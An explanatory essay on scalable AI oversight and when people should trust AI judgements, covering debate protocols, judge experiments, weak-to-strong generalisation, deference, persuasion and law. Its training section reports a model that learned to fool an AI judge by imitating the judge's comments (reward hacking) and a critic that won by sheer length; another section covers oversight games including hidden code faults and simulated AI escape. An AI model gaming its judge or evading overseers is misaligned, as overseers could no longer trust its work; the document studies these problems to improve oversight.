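Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debate rules under which an honest model can always win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more. But the models have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version of the reasoning is short.

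In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid this by changing the second model's task. The first model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability, not find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

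For RSA-2048, the estimator could assign a probability of 50% to each of the prover's two claims. The prover can't factor the number either, so it can't identify which probability is wrong. The prover's argument requires both claims to be true, so it fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average in such cases with about as much computation as the prover uses.

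The drawback is that the method errs on the side of caution and rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps, all of them true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. The prover can hardly show that any one of these figures is too low, but together they make the conclusion only 37% likely. The method therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that a program is trustworthy may be stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential is not.

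An earlier version of the main theorem had a mistake in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists good human input as one requirement for debate to succeed, and theorems about idealised judges cannot provide that input.

### Experiments with judges

Many early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge, and debates between stronger language models helped weaker ones judge more accurately. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters finding evidence rather than from better checking.

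Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this resembles ordinary AI use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges in several earlier studies were less accurate with consultancy than with debate.

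Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Each judge's score measured how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs.

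Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge verified the criticism for itself. In the critic-judge pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less for itself once it had a critic. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs.

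Two studies from October 2026 tested people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the people started with a false general belief about the topic. Either two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in a debate, or one copy argued as a consultant. The table also includes two language models that judged debates.

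| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Individual people, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate improved individuals' accuracy from below the 50% expected from guessing to slightly above it, but they were still wrong in about two cases out of five. The language models had less room to improve because they started at 85%, and the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

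In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong.

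The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so typical rhetoric might have less effect. But training against human judges would give a model a much stronger incentive to learn what sways them.

### Training models to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when models do train against a judge, although their judge was a weaker language model. One model worked on competition-style mathematics problems and earned a reward when the judge accepted its answer. The judge had no answer key, but the researchers did, so they could see when the judge was wrong.

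Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by writing comments that looked like the judge's own remarks. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse.

The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the answer key set the reward. Debate therefore recovered

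(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the model lost by having a fallible judge. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words, which solved this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. In a separate test, they used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth, so a debater that has found the mistake may still lose.

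### When the gap in ability grows

Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a deceptive opponent, and gave the players Elo ratings. In the debate game, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not win more. In the game with hidden faults in code, attackers gained more from being stronger than inspectors did.

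They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which would then become trusted and oversee the next. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages that each worked 90% of the time would all work only 59% of the time. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, they estimated an overall success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden faults and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. The rates were lower for larger gaps. The games were simple and the models are now old, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how well oversight of current systems would work.

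### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Another approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, doesn't rely on people checking the strong system's reasoning. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, hoping that the strong model (the student) would learn the task without copying the mistakes of the weak one (its teacher). This can work because the student may already have much of the ability it needs, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Results are scored so that 0 means the student does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full ability. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people reached 0.23 in a week with a pair of very small models. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. Calculating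 the score also requires the right answers, so on a question that nobody can check, people couldn't tell whether a student had learned to answer correctly or to give the answers its teacher would give.

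## When should people rely on AI judgements they cannot follow?

When people can't check an answer, they can still ask whether its source deserves their trust, as they do every day with human experts. Few patients have read the trials behind their blood-pressure tablets, and few drivers have checked the load calculations for the bridges they cross. Philosophers use the term "deference" for accepting a conclusion because of its source rather than because one has seen the reasons for it.

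### What people have to go on

Patients have several good reasons to trust a doctor. The doctor and the profession have a track record. A second doctor can look at the same scan and disagree. A careless doctor may have to pay damages or stop practising. And most doctors want their patients to recover.

An AI system can have a better-documented track record than any doctor, because researchers can test it on thousands of cases with known answers. But that record applies only to the version tested, and companies often replace their models. Anyone can get a rival opinion from another company's model, but models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. Accountability is weaker because a model has no licence to lose, so the blame has to fall on the company that built it or the person who used it. Shared interests are also hard to establish, because a model's behaviour depends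 on what its training rewarded. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics problems learned to fool its judge because it was rewarded for the judge's approval.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to chatbots, contrasts trust in clinicians with trust in tools. Patients trust a clinician because of the clinician's training and experience. People trust a tool such as a calculator because of its design and because it has worked for them before, without asking whether it has their interests at heart. If an AI system's record were as good and as consistent as a calculator's, perhaps people could rely on it without the other grounds for trust as well.

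### Trust without explanation

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a view of this kind in reply to Humphreys's work on epistemic opacity. They accept that nobody can survey all the steps of a large computer simulation, but argue that a scientist is still justified in believing the result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to give true results. They take this idea, called reliabilism, from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared such a process to a good espresso machine. Even if the customer doesn't know how the machine works, a good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, which a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

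A run of good results could itself be luck, so Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree
- the history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

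They are stricter than Goldman in that a scientist who relies on one of these tests should be able to say why the test itself is trustworthy.

Medicine offers some support for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Meanwhile, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Some writers conclude that a tested record is a better guide than an explanation, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one is a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a diagnosis benefits patients only through what doctors and patients do with it. A less accurate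 system might therefore do more good if doctors could interpret it.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to machine learning and argues that a high score isn't enough to justify belief. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs, some of people wanted for or convicted of crimes and the rest of people with no convictions. Given one photograph from each group, the network would tell which was which about 95% of the time. Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that a stranger is a criminal. Designers can raise such a score through their choice of data and settings, and no body of knowledge connects facial traits with crime. A defender of track records could reply that this record was too narrow, and that a network which kept its score on new faces from many countries would deserve more belief. But people would then need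 the other kinds of evidence to judge how broad a record has to be.

### A strong record in medicine

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has one of the strongest records so far. It directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how its developers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which they turned into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary, and a separate model, the gatekeeper, reveals further findings only when specifically asked for them. Every visit and test has a price, so the score reflects cost as well as accuracy.

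In a paper published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, points out that the physicians worked alone, although specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. It also says that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models, so MAI-DxO's track record applies to its pairing with a particular model. The gatekeeper also provides information more reliably than real patients, who can forget symptoms. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes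 that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

In April 2026, a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported grading an OpenAI reasoning model's diagnoses of real emergency patients at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

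Judged by Durán and Formanek's list, MAI-DxO does well on validation but has almost no history of use. That is a reason to run the hospital study, but not yet to hand over diagnosis. Still, a patient with a puzzling illness who can see only a generalist already has some reason to want MAI-DxO's opinion.

### How a good record can mislead

Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a system that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. The system's record supported using it to predict deaths under existing care, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous, because asthma patients sent home would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

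A record can also mislead when conditions stay the same, because it is an average. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks on which the system knows the right answer. Between them it has to guess from the nearest pylons, and its guesses are worst in the middle of long spans. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer would say that the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

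0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A person who can accept an average of up to 6 metres would trust the engineer's figure and step onto a bridge too dangerous for them. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

In the full model, the correct answer drifts at random from one task to the next. If the nearest pylons are at *a* and *b*, the uncertainty of the system's answer at a point *x* between them is

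(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

This is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre span and 2 in the middle of an 8-metre span. When the pylons are placed at random, the span around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average span.

Scaling adds pylons, which shortens the spans. Doubling their number would reduce the spans to 1 and 4 metres and make every crossing safer, but the walker would still spend 80% of the way on the longer ones. An article on Econlib connects this to Sutton's bitter lesson, in that more computation improves average performance without removing the surprises. According to Gans, users would gain a great deal from seeing where the pylons are, because they could then cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. Learning where the pylons are from experience is slow when there are many kinds of task.

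These results come from a simplified model, not from measurements of real systems. The model also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly across the range of possible tasks. Companies have good reason to train their systems hardest on the tasks customers bring most often, which would make the problem smaller.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation could in principle show a user when an AI system is guessing. To test this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the system's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text from the review or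 a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI system got 84%. People who saw the system's advice and a confidence figure got 89%, better than either alone, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. The explanations didn't improve accuracy further because they made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception. Explaining the system's answer helped people reject bad advice on those, possibly because most readers could spot the system's mistakes anyway.

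Experts can also follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Later work suggests that explanations may help people who can learn from the results of their decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 earlier studies. Explanations were associated with better teamwork when participants found out afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. The pattern comes from comparing different studies, so it could have other causes. Feedback also can't be enough to make explanations helpful, because Bansal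 and colleagues' participants received it after every review.

### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Besides highlighting words, a current language model can argue, and it does so more persuasively than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In one of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved them by a further 4.6 points.

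In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more factual claims. They made about 37 per conversation, but when the researchers restricted them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had made things up. But the effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

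These were mostly conversations about policy, where the researchers had no answer key, so they don't measure how often AI systems talk people into wrong answers. But they bear on how much anyone should conclude from finding an explanation convincing. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a user finds its explanation convincing in 95% of the cases where it is right and 90% of the cases where it is wrong. The odds that a convincing answer is right are

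(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 4.2 to 1

This is a probability of about 81%, hardly more than the 80% the user started with. If wrong answers came with convincing explanations only 20% of the time, the probability would rise to 95%. A convincing explanation is therefore good evidence only if the user would probably have rejected an explanation for a wrong answer. Users are unlikely to do that when the AI is a skilled persuader and they don't know the subject. The explanation may also leave out what produced the answer, as chains of thought often do.

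### Teams of people and AI systems

Many organisations let an AI system advise and a person decide, in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to see whether this works. They used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

(team's average score − average score for comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

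If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Analysis | AI studied | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mostly not generative | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 | Generative | +0.53 | −0.35 |

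People did better with advice from AI, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second finding is less certain, because only 171 of the results in the later analysis included a test of the AI system alone. Citing these averages also means relying on AI judgements, since AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 at each stage.

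The averages hide a large difference. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, teams in the 2024 analysis did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger member (+0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was stronger (−0.54). In the second case, people presumably overruled good advice. This also helps explain why people in the later analysis improved more when the AI system gave explanations. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people accept its advice will improve their scores, even if it doesn't help them recognise bad advice.

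How people work with the system may also matter. In an exploratory finding from the later analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people gained from conversing with a chatbot, especially on the hardest problems. In a comparison dataset where the AI only gave advice, teams gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong.

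### When to overrule

Overruling an AI system on yes-or-no questions improves accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. If a system is right 90% of the time, a doctor who overrules it at random will replace a right answer with a wrong one nine times out of ten. Some philosophers therefore think people should replace their own judgement with that of a more reliable authority.

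Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers this view and rejects it for AI. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered everything they know. A doctor who drops all medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict is also left with nothing to reason from if the verdict turns out to be wrong. Lange proposes that people should normally defer to a system with a clearly better record, but hold back in four situations:

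- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system
- there is evidence of bias or repeated mistakes
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees
- the user knows something that the system plausibly didn't take into account

A user can apply these conditions without following the system's reasoning. The asthma case falls under the last one, since any doctor on the ward could have explained why those patients survived. The conditions are harder to apply to a system that can read the whole medical record, because the user will less often have information the system lacks. They also require a user who is still competent.

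### Losing the skill to judge

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI to detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the system to direct their attention. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

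An experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students gives stronger causal evidence, though it concerns skills the students were still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Practice scores rose by 48% among students who used an ordinary chat version, but in a later exam without AI, these students scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

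Professional Go players, by contrast, improved after superhuman programs appeared. They studied the programs between games but still had to choose their own moves when they played. So people may keep their skills if they still do some of the work unaided. In a hospital, this could mean that doctors sometimes work without an AI system and miss adenomas it would have found, which would leave those patients worse off.

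### What the law requires

A rejected loan applicant may need to know the reason for the refusal, either to correct a mistake in the file or to challenge unfair treatment. The lender's accuracy with other applicants doesn't provide that reason.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and there is no exception for models that are hard to explain. But under the official commentary, the lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. The applicant therefore learns which factors mattered most but not how they led to the refusal.

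Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide them. The right covers certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention the system's internal computation, so an organisation could presumably comply without understanding it.

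Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so the current timetable is worth checking.

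### Questions of value

Some decisions depend on what people care about as well as on what will happen. Suppose a cancer treatment adds ten months of life on average but causes four months of severe sickness. An AI system can have a track record of predicting both figures, because hospitals can count the months, but those counts can't establish whether the treatment is worth it. A patient who would give up one month of life to avoid each month of sickness should accept the treatment, since they would give up only four months to avoid the sickness and the treatment adds ten. If they would give up three months of life for each month of sickness, they should refuse it, since the total would be twelve.

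The patient could sensibly rely on the system for the forecast and do the weighing themselves, but only if the system reports the forecast separately. A recommendation to have the treatment, given alone, already depends on a judgement about how much sickness is worth accepting for more life, and the patient may never find out what that judgement was.

Developers could try to build a system's track record on questions of value by counting how often people later agree with its advice. High agreement might mean that the advice reflected what people already valued, or that the system had persuaded them to value something else. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation of about 14 minutes can noticeably shift people's political opinions. Asking people about their priorities before they talk to the system would help to show which had happened, at least where they already have settled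 priorities.

### An overseer who can only accept or refuse

A person who can't follow an AI system's reasoning can still oversee it in useful ways. For example, a loan officer may know that the lender tested its model on people with regular salaries. If an applicant is a freelance musician, the officer can reject the model's recommendation for a good reason without knowing how the model reached it. Managers can also decide where to use a system, audit a sample of its decisions and switch it off.

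Without such knowledge, being able to accept or refuse a system's decisions adds little. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and an overseer refuses 50 at random. On average, one of those refusals stops a mistake and 49 block a correct decision. Whether this is worth doing depends on how harmful a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong acceptance. If the decision is to delete a company's database, a wrong refusal may delay work by an hour, while a wrong acceptance could be impossible to undo. If the decision is to recommend urgent surgery, a wrong refusal could be as harmful as a wrong acceptance.

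An overseer of this kind may serve mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they are held responsible for what a machine did even though they had little control over it. An organisation can test whether its overseers are in this position by adding decisions it knows are wrong to the ones they review. If they reject these no more often than the correct ones, their approval is no evidence that a decision is right.
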